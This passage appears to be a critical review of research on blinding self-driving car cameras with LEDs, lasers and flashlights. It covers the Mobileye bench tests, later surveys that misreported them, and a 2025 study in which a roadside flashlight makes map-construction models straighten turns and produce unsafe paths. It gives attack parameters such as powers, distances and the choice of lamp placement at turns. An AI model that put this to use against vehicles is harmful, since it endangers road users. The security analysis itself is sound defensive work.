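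Later papers repeated the word, which makes distance sound like much stronger protection than it is. The white LED's scores follow the inverse-square ordering reasonably well, so they give no reason to expect a steeper falloff. Even the inverse-square rule covers only how to keep the light at the lens constant. Several lamps side by side form several images on the sensor, so the same amount of light need not have the same effect on the picture.

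### Infrared, ultraviolet and laser light

The next table gives the full-power scores of all four LED sources.

| Source | Room | 50 cm | 100 cm | 150 cm | 200 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White LED | Dark | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.230 | 0.323 |
| White LED | Lit | 0.400 | 0.777 | 0.941 | 0.927 |
| Ultraviolet LED, 365 nm | Dark | 0.084 | 0.524 | 0.858 | 0.758 |
| Ultraviolet LED, 365 nm | Lit | 0.985 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
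| Infrared LED, 850 nm | Dark | 0.165 | 0.779 | 0.796 | 0.911 |
| Infrared LED, 850 nm | Lit | 0.977 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Infrared matrix, 940 nm | Dark | 0.613 | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.069 |
| Infrared matrix, 940 nm | Lit | 0.832 | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.986 |

In the lit room, the white LED disturbed the picture more than any other LED source at every distance. The ultraviolet LED and the single infrared LED had almost no effect. Petit and colleagues wrote that all the lit-room scores except the white LED's were between 0.95 and 1, but the infrared matrix scored 0.832 at 50 centimetres.

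The 2015 paper ranks the infrared matrix first and the white LED second in the dark room. The full-power scores support that order at 1 metre and beyond, but at 50 centimetres the white and ultraviolet LEDs both had lower (better) scores than the matrix. Averaged over the four distances, the white LED and the matrix were nearly tied at full power, with scores of 0.195 and 0.216. At half power the white LED was clearly ahead, averaging 0.31 to the matrix's 0.71.

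At full power in the dark, the matrix had a stronger effect at longer range. The score fell from 0.613 at 50 centimetres to 0.069 at 200, although the lens received a sixteenth of the light. Petit and colleagues stated that scores rose with distance, as they had expected, and did not discuss this exception. Auto-exposure might explain it. At close range, the camera may have shortened its exposure so much that most of the picture went black again, much as it was with the lamp off. A smaller adjustment at longer range may have left a grey haze.

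But the half-power results don't fit that explanation. At half power, the scores rose normally, from 0.161 to 0.994. Half power at 1 metre should put slightly more light on the lens than full power at 1.5 metres, yet the scores were 0.727 and 0.086 respectively. Something other than the amount of light must have changed between the runs, perhaps the direction of the matrix, the moment at which the researchers captured the picture or the state of the exposure control. Without repeated runs there is no way to tell, so this series is poor evidence for how the effect of infrared light depends on distance.

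The researchers gave the laser a single full-power score, 0.152, without specifying distance or room lighting, explaining that neither these nor the laser's power changed how well it worked. They considered the laser the most effective source, and in their picture the checkerboard disappears when it is on. Yet the white LED scored lower than the laser at 50 and 100 centimetres in the dark, so the score alone would rank the LED as stronger there. This is another sign that the score only loosely reflects blinding.

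These comparisons cannot show which colour of light is most disruptive, because the sources differed in more than colour. The matrix had 25 LEDs, the infrared spot was a single LED, and the laser concentrated its light in a beam narrower than the lens. A fair test of wavelength would keep the beam shape and the optical power reaching the lens the same for every source. The researchers had also screened the infrared sources beforehand. Petit's slides list seven in a preliminary sensitivity test, and only two of these appear in the paper's tables. The tables include just one white lamp.

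### Switching the light on suddenly

Petit and colleagues used the checkerboard test to look for light too strong for the camera's automatic controls to compensate for. In a separate experiment, they studied the camera's response before those controls settled. They replaced the checkerboard with a black curtain to make the camera as sensitive as possible, and recorded video while switching each source straight to full power. They compared the histogram of every frame with that of the first, recorded before the light came on.

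They defined the blinding time as the time from the first drop in this score to its first rise. The table gives this time in seconds, followed in brackets by the lowest score they reported for each video. A dash means they gave no blinding time.

| Source | Room | 50 cm | 100 cm | 150 cm | 200 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White LED | Dark | 1.67 (0.116) | 1.33 (0.409) | 0.43 (0.470) | 0.77 (0.551) |
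| White LED | Lit | 0.37 (0.076) | 0.40 (0.079) | 0.73 (0.367) | 0.37 (0.474) |
| Ultraviolet LED | Dark | 0.67 (0.201) | 0.63 (0.706) | – (0.969) | – (0.981) |
| Ultraviolet LED | Lit | 0.97 (0.504) | – (0.921) | – (0.945) | – (0.939) |
| Infrared LED | Dark | 4.67 (−0.017) | 2.97 (−0.001) | – (−0.035) | 4.30 (−0.064) |
| Infrared LED | Lit | 5.50 (−0.033) | 1.67 (−0.021) | 2.67 (0.027) | 5.00 (0.123) |
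| Infrared matrix | Dark | 5.30 (−0.012) | 5.47 (−0.014) | 1.67 (−0.017) | 4.67 (−0.017) |
| Infrared matrix | Lit | 6.00 (−0.016) | 3.17 (−0.041) | 4.33 (−0.022) | 1.33 (−0.027) |

The white LED blinded the camera for 0.37 to 1.67 seconds, while in four of the infrared runs the blinding lasted more than 5 seconds. For the laser, the researchers recorded the blinding time as infinite at both tested distances because the camera did not recover from the beam. They described the laser's effect elsewhere as temporary, so the camera does not appear to have suffered lasting damage.

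The infrared times are less alarming than they look. Petit and colleagues showed one run in detail, with the matrix at 50 centimetres in the dark. The score stayed near zero while the matrix was on, from about the first second of the video to the sixth. The camera returned to normal 0.3 seconds after they switched the matrix off. The reported blinding time of 5.3 seconds adds this recovery time to the roughly 5 seconds for which the experimenters left the light on.

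The score compares each picture with the one from before the light came on, so a score near zero for 5 seconds does not prove that the exposure control was still adjusting. A camera might settle within half a second on a stable picture of a bright lamp against black, and that picture would still differ from the first one for as long as the lamp stayed on. Blinding time therefore combines how long the camera takes to adapt with how different the adapted picture is from the original. This may be why Stottelaar could conclude that near-infrared sources "cannot blind" the C2-270, while the paper describes a picture that the infrared matrix left almost fully blinded.

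For the white LED, the times probably do give some indication of adaptation, since the score began to rise again within 1.67 seconds in every run. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 13 metres in 0.37 seconds and 60 metres in 1.67 seconds. But the first rise marks only the start of recovery, so the picture could have remained poor for longer. In the checkerboard test, which measured the effect of steady light, the same lamp still gave a score of 0.109 in the dark at 50 centimetres.

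The onsemi datasheet suggests that the sensor itself can react faster. Its automatic control of exposure and gain typically settles in fewer than 10 pictures, or about a sixth of a second at 60 pictures a second. Every white LED run took at least twice as long. Mobileye may have slowed the control with the sensor's settings for skipping pictures or smoothing the adjustment, or Mobileye's own software may have controlled the exposure. Petit and colleagues treated the device as a black box and could only presume that automatic exposure and automatic gain were on.

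The control also has a limited range. With the datasheet's standard timing, it can vary the exposure time from about 32 microseconds to 65 milliseconds and the amplification from one to four times. Together these allow roughly an 8,000-fold change in brightness, unless the camera maker sets narrower limits. In a dark room the control starts near the sensitive end of its range and must make a large adjustment when a lamp comes on. This could be why the white LED's two longest blinding times both occurred in the dark at close range. In the lit room the times show no trend with distance.

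The researchers concluded that neither room lighting nor distance had much influence in this experiment. That fits the infrared results, where nearly all the lowest scores are close to zero, but not the white LED results. The white LED's lowest score rose from 0.116 at 50 centimetres to 0.551 at 200 centimetres in the dark, and from 0.076 to 0.474 over the same distances in the lit room. Sudden white light had a strong effect in the lit room, where the lowest score at 1 metre was 0.079, against 0.777 for steady light in the checkerboard test. Some of that difference must come from the change of background from a checkerboard to a black curtain, which gives a narrow histogram that a small shift in brightness can displace.

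Petit and colleagues suggested that repeated bursts of light would be harder for a system to detect than a constant beam. They switched the light on only once in each test, so they did not measure the effect of repeated bursts.

### From the laboratory to the road

Petit summed up the camera attacks in the slides: "Fooling camera-based systems is easy and cheap." In the paper, he and his co-authors acknowledged that attacking moving vehicles outdoors would be harder, mainly because aiming would be more difficult, but they expected similar results there and argued that working indoors did not weaken their findings.

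The white LED's results suggest the opposite, since its score at 1 metre rose from 0.118 in the dark room (0 lux) to 0.777 in the lit room (250 lux). A sunlit road under 63,000 lux receives about 250 times as much light as the lit room, so in daylight even the clear effect at 50 centimetres could shrink to little more than the lamp's own image. The comparison favours the researchers' view more at night, because a street-lit road is dimmer than their lit room, but they took no measurements between 0 and 250 lux.

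The longest distance tested, 2 metres, is very short for traffic. A car at 130 kilometres per hour covers it in about 0.06 seconds, during which the camera takes three or four pictures. The data do not show what the white LED would do to the picture from 20 metres away. The experiments also did not vary the aiming angle or the field angle, although both change as a car approaches a lamp beside the road.

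The histograms also don't directly show whether the device would miss an object. Petit and colleagues tested this in one demonstration. They played dashboard-camera footage on an iPad in front of the camera and connected the C2-270 to a simulator that reported a speed of 130 kilometres per hour. The C2-270 detected the vehicle ahead without interference, but its display went blank when they turned on the red laser.

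They did not report the same demonstration with the white LED. They wrote that the camera could no longer recognise a vehicle carrying several LEDs, but gave no measurements or detection rates. The scene in the iPad demonstration was also dimmer than a daytime road, since a tablet screen typically has a luminance of a few hundred candela per square metre and sunlit asphalt can reach 2,000. Kim's lecture slides from the Korean university KAIST, *Attacking Self-driving Cars*, mention a separate unpublished test in which an infrared laser blinded a newer Mobileye 560. The slides give no measurements and do not mention a white lamp.

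The display was blank in the iPad demonstration, which means that the C2-270's "Low Visibility" indicator, which Mobileye's manual associates with bad weather and a dirty windshield, did not come on. According to the manual, the device also shows no distance reading when the vehicle in front is more than 2.5 seconds away, so a driver looking at the display could have mistaken a blinded camera for an open road.

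## The 2016 LED test and how later papers reported both early tests

The year after the Mobileye experiments, a Chinese group also shone an LED, a red laser and an infrared lamp at a camera. The group consisted of Yan and Xu of Zhejiang University and Liu of the security company Qihoo 360. Their study of car sensors, *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the experiment in a short section and deals mostly with radar and ultrasonic parking sensors. They presented it at the hacker conference DEF CON on 7 August 2016, according to the conference's listing for the talk, *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016).

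### A board, a camera and three lights

The researchers set up a calibration board 1 metre in front of the camera. They pointed each light either at the board or straight at the camera, watched the picture and compared tonal distributions, as Petit and colleagues had done.

| Light | Aimed at the board | Aimed at the camera |
|---|---|---|
| LED spot, 800 milliwatts | Hid the centre of the board | Whited out the whole picture |
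| Red laser, 650 nm | Almost no effect | No usable picture for about 3 seconds |
| Infrared LED, 850 nm | No effect | No effect |

Yan and colleagues tested a single camera on a bench. They did not name the camera or report its field of view, the light level in the room or the distance between the LED and the camera. They showed the tonal distributions as graphs without calculating scores, so nobody can rank their LED against the one from 2015. They did not give the LED's colour either, but they listed it separately from the infrared LED, so it presumably gave visible light and was probably white.

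The lamp's brightness is uncertain because the 800 milliwatts could be optical or electrical power and the beam width is unknown. A white LED with that rating could produce anywhere from about 250 candela (electrical power, a 40-degree cone) to about 10,000 candela (optical power, a 10-degree cone).

Lighting up the board hides it in a different way than shining a lamp into the lens does. Extra light on a matt board brightens its dark and pale parts by the same factor, so the pattern stays visible until even the dark parts saturate. Suppose the dark parts reflect 5 per cent of the light and the pale parts 80 per cent, and the exposure fills the pale pixels to half their capacity. The dark pixels are then only a thirty-second full, so the board needs 32 times as much light to saturate both. A concentrated beam could saturate both at the centre if the rest of the picture stayed dim enough to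 keep the exposure long. A glossy board would need less light, because it also reflects some of it like a mirror.

The whiteout is harder to explain, because the lamp's image normally covers only a small part of the picture and stray light would have to whiten the rest. In the model based on the measurements of Ritt and colleagues, a 1,000-candela lamp 2 metres away whitens the picture out to about 240 pixels from the lamp's image, in a scene as dim as a street at night. The corners of a 1,920 by 1,080 picture are about 1,100 pixels from its centre, so whitening all of it takes about 21 times as much light. The same lamp would have to be roughly 44 centimetres away to provide that much. A short distance, a dim room or a lens that scatters more light than the ones in the model probably contributed a lot to the result.

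The whiteout may also have been brief. Yan and colleagues wrote that the LED's "blinding time" depended on the camera's refresh rate and on distance, but they gave no times. The phrase suggests that the picture came back, perhaps once auto-exposure had adapted. If so, the whiteout was the camera's initial response to the light, and the effect of a steady lamp on this camera is unknown.

The researchers examined the laser more closely than the LED. They wobbled the beam to imitate a hand-held pointer. This made the picture less bright, because the beam spent less time on each part of the sensor, but the picture was still unusable. A few seconds of direct laser light at close range left a permanent mark on the sensor. They reported no damage from the LED, which fits the estimate that a white LED's image on the sensor is more than a thousand times too weak to burn it.

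### What the two source positions show about angle

The diagram of the set-up shows two light sources, one at 15 degrees to the line between the board and the camera and the other at 45 degrees. Yan and colleagues gave no separate results for the two positions, so the effect of angle can't be determined. They call both sources laser emitters in the caption, so it isn't clear that the LED was ever in either position. Their wording could also mean that the source at 15 degrees pointed at the camera and the one at 45 degrees at the board, in which case the target changed along with the angle.

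If a lamp points straight at the camera, its aiming angle is zero wherever it stands. The 15 or 45 degrees would then be the field angle, assuming the camera faced the board squarely. With the 6-millimetre lens from the earlier example, a lamp at 15 degrees appears about 540 pixels from the centre of the picture, while one at 45 degrees is outside the picture and can only add stray light. There is no way to tell whether both positions were in the test camera's view without knowing its field of view.

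A lamp pointed at the board from 45 degrees puts about 27 per cent less light on each square centimetre than it does from 15 degrees at the same distance. This difference affects how brightly the board is lit, but not how a camera responds to a lamp in its view.

Aiming the LED at the camera whited out the whole picture, while aiming it at the board hid only the board's centre. Turning this lamp away from the lens therefore greatly reduced its effect. Two directions are too few to show how quickly the effect fades between them, which would depend mainly on the width of the beam.

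### Why infrared light gave different results

Petit and colleagues had found that an 850-nanometre LED could strongly disturb the Mobileye camera, but Yan and colleagues saw no effect at the same wavelength. Yan's team wrote, "We assume it is due to narrow frequency band of filters on the camera", and took this as a sign of good hardware. They did not report checking the camera for a filter or measuring its sensitivity to infrared light.

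Room lighting could explain part of the disagreement. In the 2015 checkerboard test, the 850-nanometre LED had a clear effect in the dark but almost none in the lit room. But when Petit and colleagues switched the same LED on suddenly, it strongly disturbed the picture in both rooms. Yan and colleagues did not report the light level in their 2016 paper. Their infrared lamp may also have been weaker, since they gave a power only for the visible LED.

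A filter is still the most likely explanation. A camera that responds to 850 nanometres should at least show a bright spot when an infrared lamp points straight at it, but Yan and colleagues observed no effect. The Mobileye's sensor, by contrast, has enhanced sensitivity to near-infrared light.

*Self driving Perception*, a set of lecture slides from the Korean university KAIST, also shows an infrared laser blinding a camera, probably in the same unpublished test that Kim's slides mention. The laser's wavelength was 780 nanometres, just beyond visible red, so a filter that blocks 850 nanometres may let some of its light through. The KAIST slides therefore add a second case of infrared blinding but cannot show why the two LED tests differed. The visible LED, which an infrared filter does not block, affected the camera in both studies.

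### The Tesla in the abstract

Yan and colleagues tested attacks on the Tesla Model S's radar and ultrasonic sensors. They wrote in their abstract that their attacks "caused the Tesla's blindness and malfunction". Because the paper also covers cameras, a reader could easily conclude that they had blinded a Tesla's camera.

In the radar experiment, a stationary Tesla detected a cart of equipment 2 to 3 metres ahead and displayed it as a car. When the researchers transmitted radio waves in the radar's frequency band, the car disappeared from the display, and it returned when they stopped. They also used ultrasound to drown out the echoes that the parking sensors rely on. The Tesla then failed to detect obstacles and, when parking itself, ran into them. The camera section mentions the Tesla only as an example of a car whose camera reads lane markings and road signs.

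The slides for the talk, Liu, Yan and Xu's *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles*, confirm this division. They list the Tesla, an Audi, a Volkswagen and a Ford under ultrasonic sensors, and only the Tesla under radar. But USSLab's project page, *Securing Sensors of Self-Driving Vehicles*, repeats the sentence about the Tesla's blindness without saying which sensors it refers to.

Yan and colleagues added to the confusion in their conclusion, where they wrote that all three kinds of sensor were vulnerable and "caused malfunction in the automotive system". For the camera, they had shown only that its picture became unusable. They expected this to make a car swerve or brake, but they tested the camera on a bench, without a car, and did not run any driving software on the pictures.

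Two surveys from 2020 avoid this mistake. Pham and Xiong, in *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, note that the 2016 paper does not identify the camera. A table in *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* lists both early camera tests as physical experiments, but not as experiments on autonomous vehicles.

### How "exponentially" became a reason to dismiss LEDs

In *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the mistaken claim that the light needed grows exponentially with distance, stating it in terms of the lamp's power. From this, they concluded that an LED must be within a few metres of the camera and in a dark environment, which they considered "less practical" than using a laser. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) contains the same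 passage almost word for word, so the two are effectively one assessment.

The 2015 measurements support only part of that assessment. In the lit room, the white LED had little measured effect at 1.5 metres and beyond, but it clearly disturbed the picture at 50 centimetres, so darkness was not essential. In the dark room, the disturbance was still strong at 2 metres, the longest distance tested, so the maximum range is unknown. The results come from one lamp of unknown intensity, and a stronger one would reach further.

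After setting LEDs aside, Zhang and colleagues modelled a laser. They added a round, blurred bright spot at a random position in driving pictures 1,242 pixels wide and 375 high. The spot's radius varied from 187 to 375 pixels, so a centred spot would cover between about a quarter and 58 per cent of the picture, counting its faint outer parts. They ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, on 1,000 pictures with and without a spot. The spot lowered the detector's average precision for cars, a score that reflects both missed cars and false detections, from 84.62 to 61.53 per cent.

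This is better evidence about detection than either early test provides, but the spots were added digitally. Zhang and colleagues called their pictures equivalent to the results of the earlier experiments. In the 2015 laser picture, however, the whole checkerboard disappeared, and in 2016 the laser left no usable picture. A digital spot changes only the area it covers, whereas a real lamp can also cause haze and make auto-exposure darken the scene. The drop in precision may therefore understate the effect of a laser as strong as those used in the bench tests. It could overstate the effect of a distant LED, because the lamp's image and the white patch around it would usually be much smaller than the digital spots.

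### Other changes in the retelling

*Towards robust sensing* also describes LED attacks as limited, but by range. It says the 2015 sudden-light attack is effective only within 50 to 200 centimetres. Petit and colleagues tested only that range, and they reported strong effects from infrared light at both ends of it. The survey also calls the evaluation "simulated", although its own table indicates that the researchers used a real camera and real lamps. Its description of the pictures as low-quality is fairer, since the published ones measured only 320 by 240 pixels.

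In their survey, Pham and Xiong dated the Mobileye test to 2014 and wrote that the camera never recovered from "a quick burst" of laser light. Petit and colleagues had recorded an infinite blinding time, but for a laser that they left on, and they described its effect as temporary. Readers of the survey could think that a short flash had destroyed the camera. The survey also gives the recovery time after infrared light as more than 5 seconds, but in the one run that Petit and colleagues showed in detail, the lamp was on for most of that time.

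Pham and Xiong presented an assumption about infrared light as a finding. They wrote that the 2016 paper had "pointed out" that infrared LEDs could not blind a camera because of its filters. This wording leaves out the uncertainty about whether the camera had such a filter, and makes a result from one unnamed camera sound like a general rule.

Visible LEDs received little attention in either survey. Pham and Xiong left the white LED out of their account of the 2015 work, although it had disturbed the picture more than any other LED in the lit-room checkerboard test. They did mention that an LED could blind the camera tested in 2016. *Towards robust sensing* reported the laser and infrared results from 2016 but omitted the LED that had whited out the picture.

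More recent papers describe the early work in general terms. Kühr and colleagues cited the Mobileye test as their example from cars and *Remote Attacks on Drones Vision Sensors* (Fu, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) as an example from drones. They called blinding an uncontrolled attack that does not persist and typically causes a denial of service of the overall system. Neither early test found lasting damage from an LED, although the laser in the 2016 test permanently damaged the camera. Neither test included a system that drives a car.

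Domeke and colleagues wrote that continuous strong light broadly overexposes the picture, and cited the Mobileye test in support. The laser and the LED at close range did this, but the white LED's scores in the lit room at 1.5 and 2 metres do not show such an effect. They also cited Li and Chen's *Adversarial RAW* for the same claim, but it concerns an attack on the way software resizes images.

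## The 2025 test of roadside flashlights on map-building models

Lou and colleagues measured how a roadside flashlight affected the map that software drew from camera pictures, and the path that a planner chose on that map. They presented the study at the computer security conference CCS in October 2025. It combines simulations on recorded drives with tests on a real car. The bench tests of 2015 and 2016 had mostly measured a lamp's effect on the pictures themselves.

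The flashlight emitted 3,000 lumens and was probably a white LED, although the paper does not name the type of lamp. The researchers also tested printed boards with patterns computed to mislead the model, and the paper's headline figures cover both methods.

### Drawing a map while driving

Many self-driving systems plan their path on a high-definition map, which gives the positions of lanes and road edges to within centimetres. These maps are expensive to make and go out of date, so some systems build their own from the car's sensors as it drives, which is called online map construction. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting map as a set of lines seen from above, each with a confidence score and labelled as a road boundary, lane divider or pedestrian crossing. The planner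 may steer the car across a boundary that is missing from the map, or make it stop or swerve for one that doesn't exist.

Most of the tests used a model called MapTR. Its first stage merges pictures from six cameras around the car into one overhead representation of the ground. Its second stage draws each line as a series of points, with the lines influencing one another. This helps when a parked truck hides one side of the road, because the two sides usually run parallel. When they do not, the influence of the visible side can cause the model to draw the hidden side in the wrong shape.

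MapTR's maps contain errors even without interference. Wang and colleagues ran the model on 6,008 unaltered samples from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and it missed at least one boundary or divider in 97.5 per cent of them. Most of these errors were slightly shortened lines that did not affect the planner.

### The bias towards symmetric roads

Lou and colleagues call a scene symmetric if its left and right road boundaries have similar or mirrored shapes, as on a straight road. In an asymmetric scene, such as a fork or a merge, one boundary turns away while the other stays fairly straight. The team took 100 scenes of each kind from nuScenes, with no lamp in the pictures, and checked whether two models drew each road as symmetric or asymmetric.

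| Model | Actual road | Drawn as symmetric | Drawn as asymmetric | No boundary drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | Symmetric | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| MapTR | Asymmetric | 31 | 69 | 0 |
| VectorMapNet | Symmetric | 89 | 7 | 4 |
| VectorMapNet | Asymmetric | 60 | 32 | 8 |

MapTR therefore drew about a third of the asymmetric roads as symmetric. The study's text gives the number as 35 rather than 31, but the row adds up to 100 only with 31. MapTR also drew 19 symmetric roads as asymmetric, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20. VectorMapNet shows a much clearer bias, with 60 errors towards symmetry and 7 towards asymmetry.

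One likely cause is the training data. Only 2,471 of the 10,305 training frames that Lou and colleagues classified were asymmetric, so a model with little evidence will be right more often if it draws a symmetric road. They also blame how the lines influence one another and a format that lets each line take almost any shape.

To measure MapTR's uncertainty, the researchers ran it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and measured how much the results varied. The uncertainty score was 0.178 when the model wrongly drew an asymmetric road as symmetric, and 0.464 when it drew a road as asymmetric. The model was more confident when it made this mistake than when it drew an asymmetric road, so the mistake would be hard to catch by checking the model's confidence.

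### The simulated lamp

For the simulations, the researchers added a bright spot to recorded pictures. They first calculated where a lamp at a given position would appear in each camera's view, using the same lens geometry as the earlier field-angle examples.

They then drew a Gaussian blur around that point. A Gaussian spot has the brightness

B(r) = B₀ exp(−r² / 2σ²)

at a distance of r pixels from its centre, where σ sets its width. The light's strength followed the inverse-square law, and the radius of the blur shrank more slowly, with the logarithm of distance. They did not publish the constants that turn 3,000 lumens at a given distance into a spot of a given size.

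Lou and colleagues cite the 2015 Mobileye test and the digital spots of Zhang and colleagues for this method, but neither source supplies the method's constants. The 2015 test did not measure any LED beyond 2 metres, and Zhang and colleagues chose their spot sizes at random to represent a laser. Lou and colleagues report no comparison between their simulated spots and photographs of the flashlight, so the simulated spots could be too large or too small.

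The Gaussian shape of the spot is also doubtful, because a Gaussian fades very quickly. At four times the radius where it has dropped to half its peak, its brightness is 1/65,536 of the peak. The stray-light formula based on the lens measurements of Ritt and colleagues still gives 1/17 of the peak at the same point. A Gaussian spot therefore leaves out most of the haze that a real lens spreads across the picture.

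The test also leaves out auto-exposure. For *Improving Lens Flare Removal with General-Purpose Pipeline and Multiple Light Sources Recovery*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2023) took 100 pictures with an iPhone 13 Pro to compare scenes with and without a strong light. The average exposure time fell from about 1/1,000 of a second to 1/13,000 when the light was in view. A car camera may react differently from a phone, but a 13-fold change is large enough to affect how well a model detects an unlit road edge.

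The round blur also leaves out ghosts, as well as the streaks and iris shapes in *FlareX* (2025), a set of computer-generated flares for training image-repair software. Because the simulation uses one kind of spot for every camera, it cannot show whether a better lens would help. It also cannot test HDR, because it adds the spot after the camera has produced the picture.

As the researchers describe it, the spot depends on the lamp's distance but not on ambient light, so it is the same at noon and at midnight. This probably exaggerates the effect in daylight, while leaving out haze and darkening probably understates it at night. The study also held the lamp's brightness, beam angle and colour fixed and reported no results by distance, so it provides little evidence of how any of these changes the effect.

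### What the simulated flashlight did to maps and paths

The researchers found 407 asymmetric frames among 2,095 usable ones and drew 100 of them at random for the main simulations. They tried to cause two kinds of error. Road straightening makes a turn disappear from the map. An early turn moves the bend in the road boundary closer to the car, so a path that looks safe on the map may cross the real edge.

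Average precision measures how well the drawn lines match the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives the tolerances for a match as 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres. The next table gives MapTR's results with the flashlight alone. In the rows marked "random search", the researchers tried up to 400 random roadside positions in each scene and kept the most harmful one. The rows marked "guided search" show their own method, with the same limit.

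| Condition | Road boundaries | Lane dividers | Pedestrian crossings | Mean | Frames with a planning failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp | 48.9 | 54.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 | 27 unreachable, 10 unsafe |
| Straightening, random search | 43.3 | 48.4 | 34.9 | 42.2 | 34 unreachable |
| Straightening, guided search | 39.9 | 44.4 | 36.4 | 40.2 | 44 unreachable |
| Early turn, random search | 47.3 | 53.2 | 35.7 | 45.4 | 22 unsafe |
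| Early turn, guided search | 46.2 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 44.4 | 27 unsafe |

The abstract reports that average precision fell by up to 9.9 per cent. This was a drop of 9.9 points for road boundaries, caused by the printed board. The flashlight lowered the score by up to 9.8 points, for lane dividers, and by 9.0 points for road boundaries.

The abstract also reports that up to 44 per cent of targeted routes became unreachable. The flashlight and the board both reached that figure, which is the share of frames in which the planner failed to reach at least one of its goals. The planner already failed to do so in 27 of the 100 frames without a lamp, so the flashlight added 17. Similarly, the abstract describes unsafe paths as increasing "by up to 27%", but the flashlight raised the rate from 10 to 27 per cent, and the board reached only 21 per cent.

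In these tests, a planned path counted as unsafe if it crossed the real road boundary. The planner worked from the map alone, without a separate system to detect a kerb or wall, so the rate of unsafe paths is not a crash rate. The results are also for the worst lamp position found in each scene, so they do not show how often a lamp in an arbitrary place would cause problems.

Small changes in average precision could still greatly affect planning. The early-turn flashlight lowered mean precision by only 2.7 points but added 17 unsafe frames. A score averaged over every line in the map hardly changes when one boundary moves by a metre or two, even if the car is about to turn there.

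### Other models

Other models showed the same effect as MapTR. With the road-straightening flashlight, unreachable frames rose from 17 to 30 per cent for a newer model called MapQR and from 19 to 36 per cent for another, GeMap. Hu and colleagues repeated the single-lamp simulation on the same 100 scenes and found rises from 26 to 40 per cent for MGMap and from 26 to 41 per cent for DAMap. These are useful checks, but they come from the same group and use the same scenes and idealised lamp.

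Hu and colleagues also looked at scenes where an attack with a single lamp had failed. The lamp hid part of one boundary, but the model reconstructed the bend from another boundary that was still visible and showed the road turning. The influence of one line on another can therefore protect the map as well as corrupt it.

Adding lidar reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. When GeMap used both cameras and lidar, the flashlight raised the share of unreachable frames from 15 to 27 per cent and the share of unsafe frames from 10 to 18 per cent. With cameras alone, the share of unsafe frames rose from 10 to 26 per cent.

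Lou and colleagues report a far larger effect on VAD, a single model that turns camera pictures into a driving path. The road-straightening flashlight raised the average error of its path from 0.77 to 3.71 metres. But all four attacks, which used either the flashlight or the board for each of the two goals, gave errors between 3.69 and 3.71 metres. Such different disturbances should not produce almost identical errors, so something they shared, perhaps the way the altered pictures entered the model, may have caused much of the increase. When Wang and colleagues gave VAD pictures with their version of the printed board, its path moved by only about 0.46 metres on average. They had designed the board for MapTR, so the two tests are not equivalent, but the difference is another reason to doubt Lou and colleagues' VAD result.

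### Why the scene matters

The study's appendix contains a more direct test of the symmetry bias. The researchers compared 100 symmetric, 100 asymmetric and 100 randomly selected frames, again with MapTR. In one set of simulations, they looked for the flashlight position that distorted the road boundaries most, in any direction. In the other, they tried to make a symmetric road look asymmetric, or the reverse. The table gives the average precision for road boundaries.

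| Scenes | No lamp | Any distortion | Reversing the type of road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 60.4 | 52.0 | 59.2 |
| Random selection | 54.3 | 47.8 | 51.4 |
| Asymmetric | 48.9 | 38.6 | 40.8 |

Using a flashlight to distort the road caused a drop of 8.4 points in symmetric scenes and 10.3 in asymmetric ones. The gap was much larger when the flashlight was used to reverse the type of road, with a drop of 1.2 points in symmetric scenes and 8.1 in asymmetric ones. It was fairly easy to make the model miss an existing turn but hard to make it draw a turn on a straight road.

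Partial blinding therefore does the most harm where the model already relies on its default prediction of a straight road. If a lamp hides a stretch of ordinary straight road, that prediction is usually correct and the map barely changes, but the same white patch over the start of a turn removes the main evidence against it. The share of the picture that the patch covers is a poor measure of the danger unless one also knows what the patch hides.

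### Tests on a real car

The researchers also ran MapTR on images from a six-camera test car on closed roads in an industrial park. They first compared three conditions in one symmetric and one asymmetric scene. Without the flashlight, MapTR drew both roads correctly. With the flashlight at a random roadside position, it slightly distorted the asymmetric road but kept the turn. With the flashlight at the position selected using their method, it drew the asymmetric road as straight. The symmetric scene was unaffected in both flashlight conditions.

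This result agrees with the simulations, but it comes from only one random position in one scene of each kind. It shows that the lamp's position can determine the outcome, but it is too little data to estimate the odds for a randomly placed lamp.

The researchers then tested eight asymmetric scenes (five, according to the introduction). The model drew one of the eight turns as a straight road without the flashlight and all eight with it, so the flashlight changed the result in seven. The early-turn error appeared in three of the eight scenes with the flashlight and in none without it. In one of those three, the boundary was missing, which the researchers counted as a success. With so few scenes, success in all eight is still compatible with a true success rate of about 65 per cent.

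The researchers took pictures from the car at one selected point in each scene and fed them to the model afterwards, so the car did not steer by the faulty maps. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the effect weakens once the car passes the lamp, but they did not measure how long a wrong map would last during a drive. A system that remembers the road from earlier pictures might correct the error, or it might keep using a wrong boundary after the lamp is out of view.

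The flashlight partly hid a turn in two camera views, which is surprising if these scenes were in daylight, as a remark about varying sunlight suggests. Its 40-degree beam has an estimated intensity of 7,900 candela. In the stray-light model from earlier, a lamp of that intensity 10 metres away adds less than a thousandth of the light of a sunlit road at a point 300 pixels from the lamp's image. The flashlight may have been closer than 10 metres, or its adjustable focus may have been set to a narrower beam. The test car's wide-angle lenses may also have scattered much more light than the laboratory lenses behind the estimate. The researchers give neither distances nor light readings, so the cause is unknown.

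In further tests, the road-straightening flashlight worked in both cloudy scenes and at night. The early-turn flashlight worked in only one of the cloudy scenes and failed at night. Lou and colleagues write that the flashlight was significantly more effective in low light because the glare was stronger. This would be expected from optics, but these few results do not show it.

In one traffic test, a passing vehicle briefly blocked the camera's view of the turn, and the model drew a straight road. The lamp's light was not needed to produce this error, which supports the view that losing sight of the turn matters more than what blocks it.

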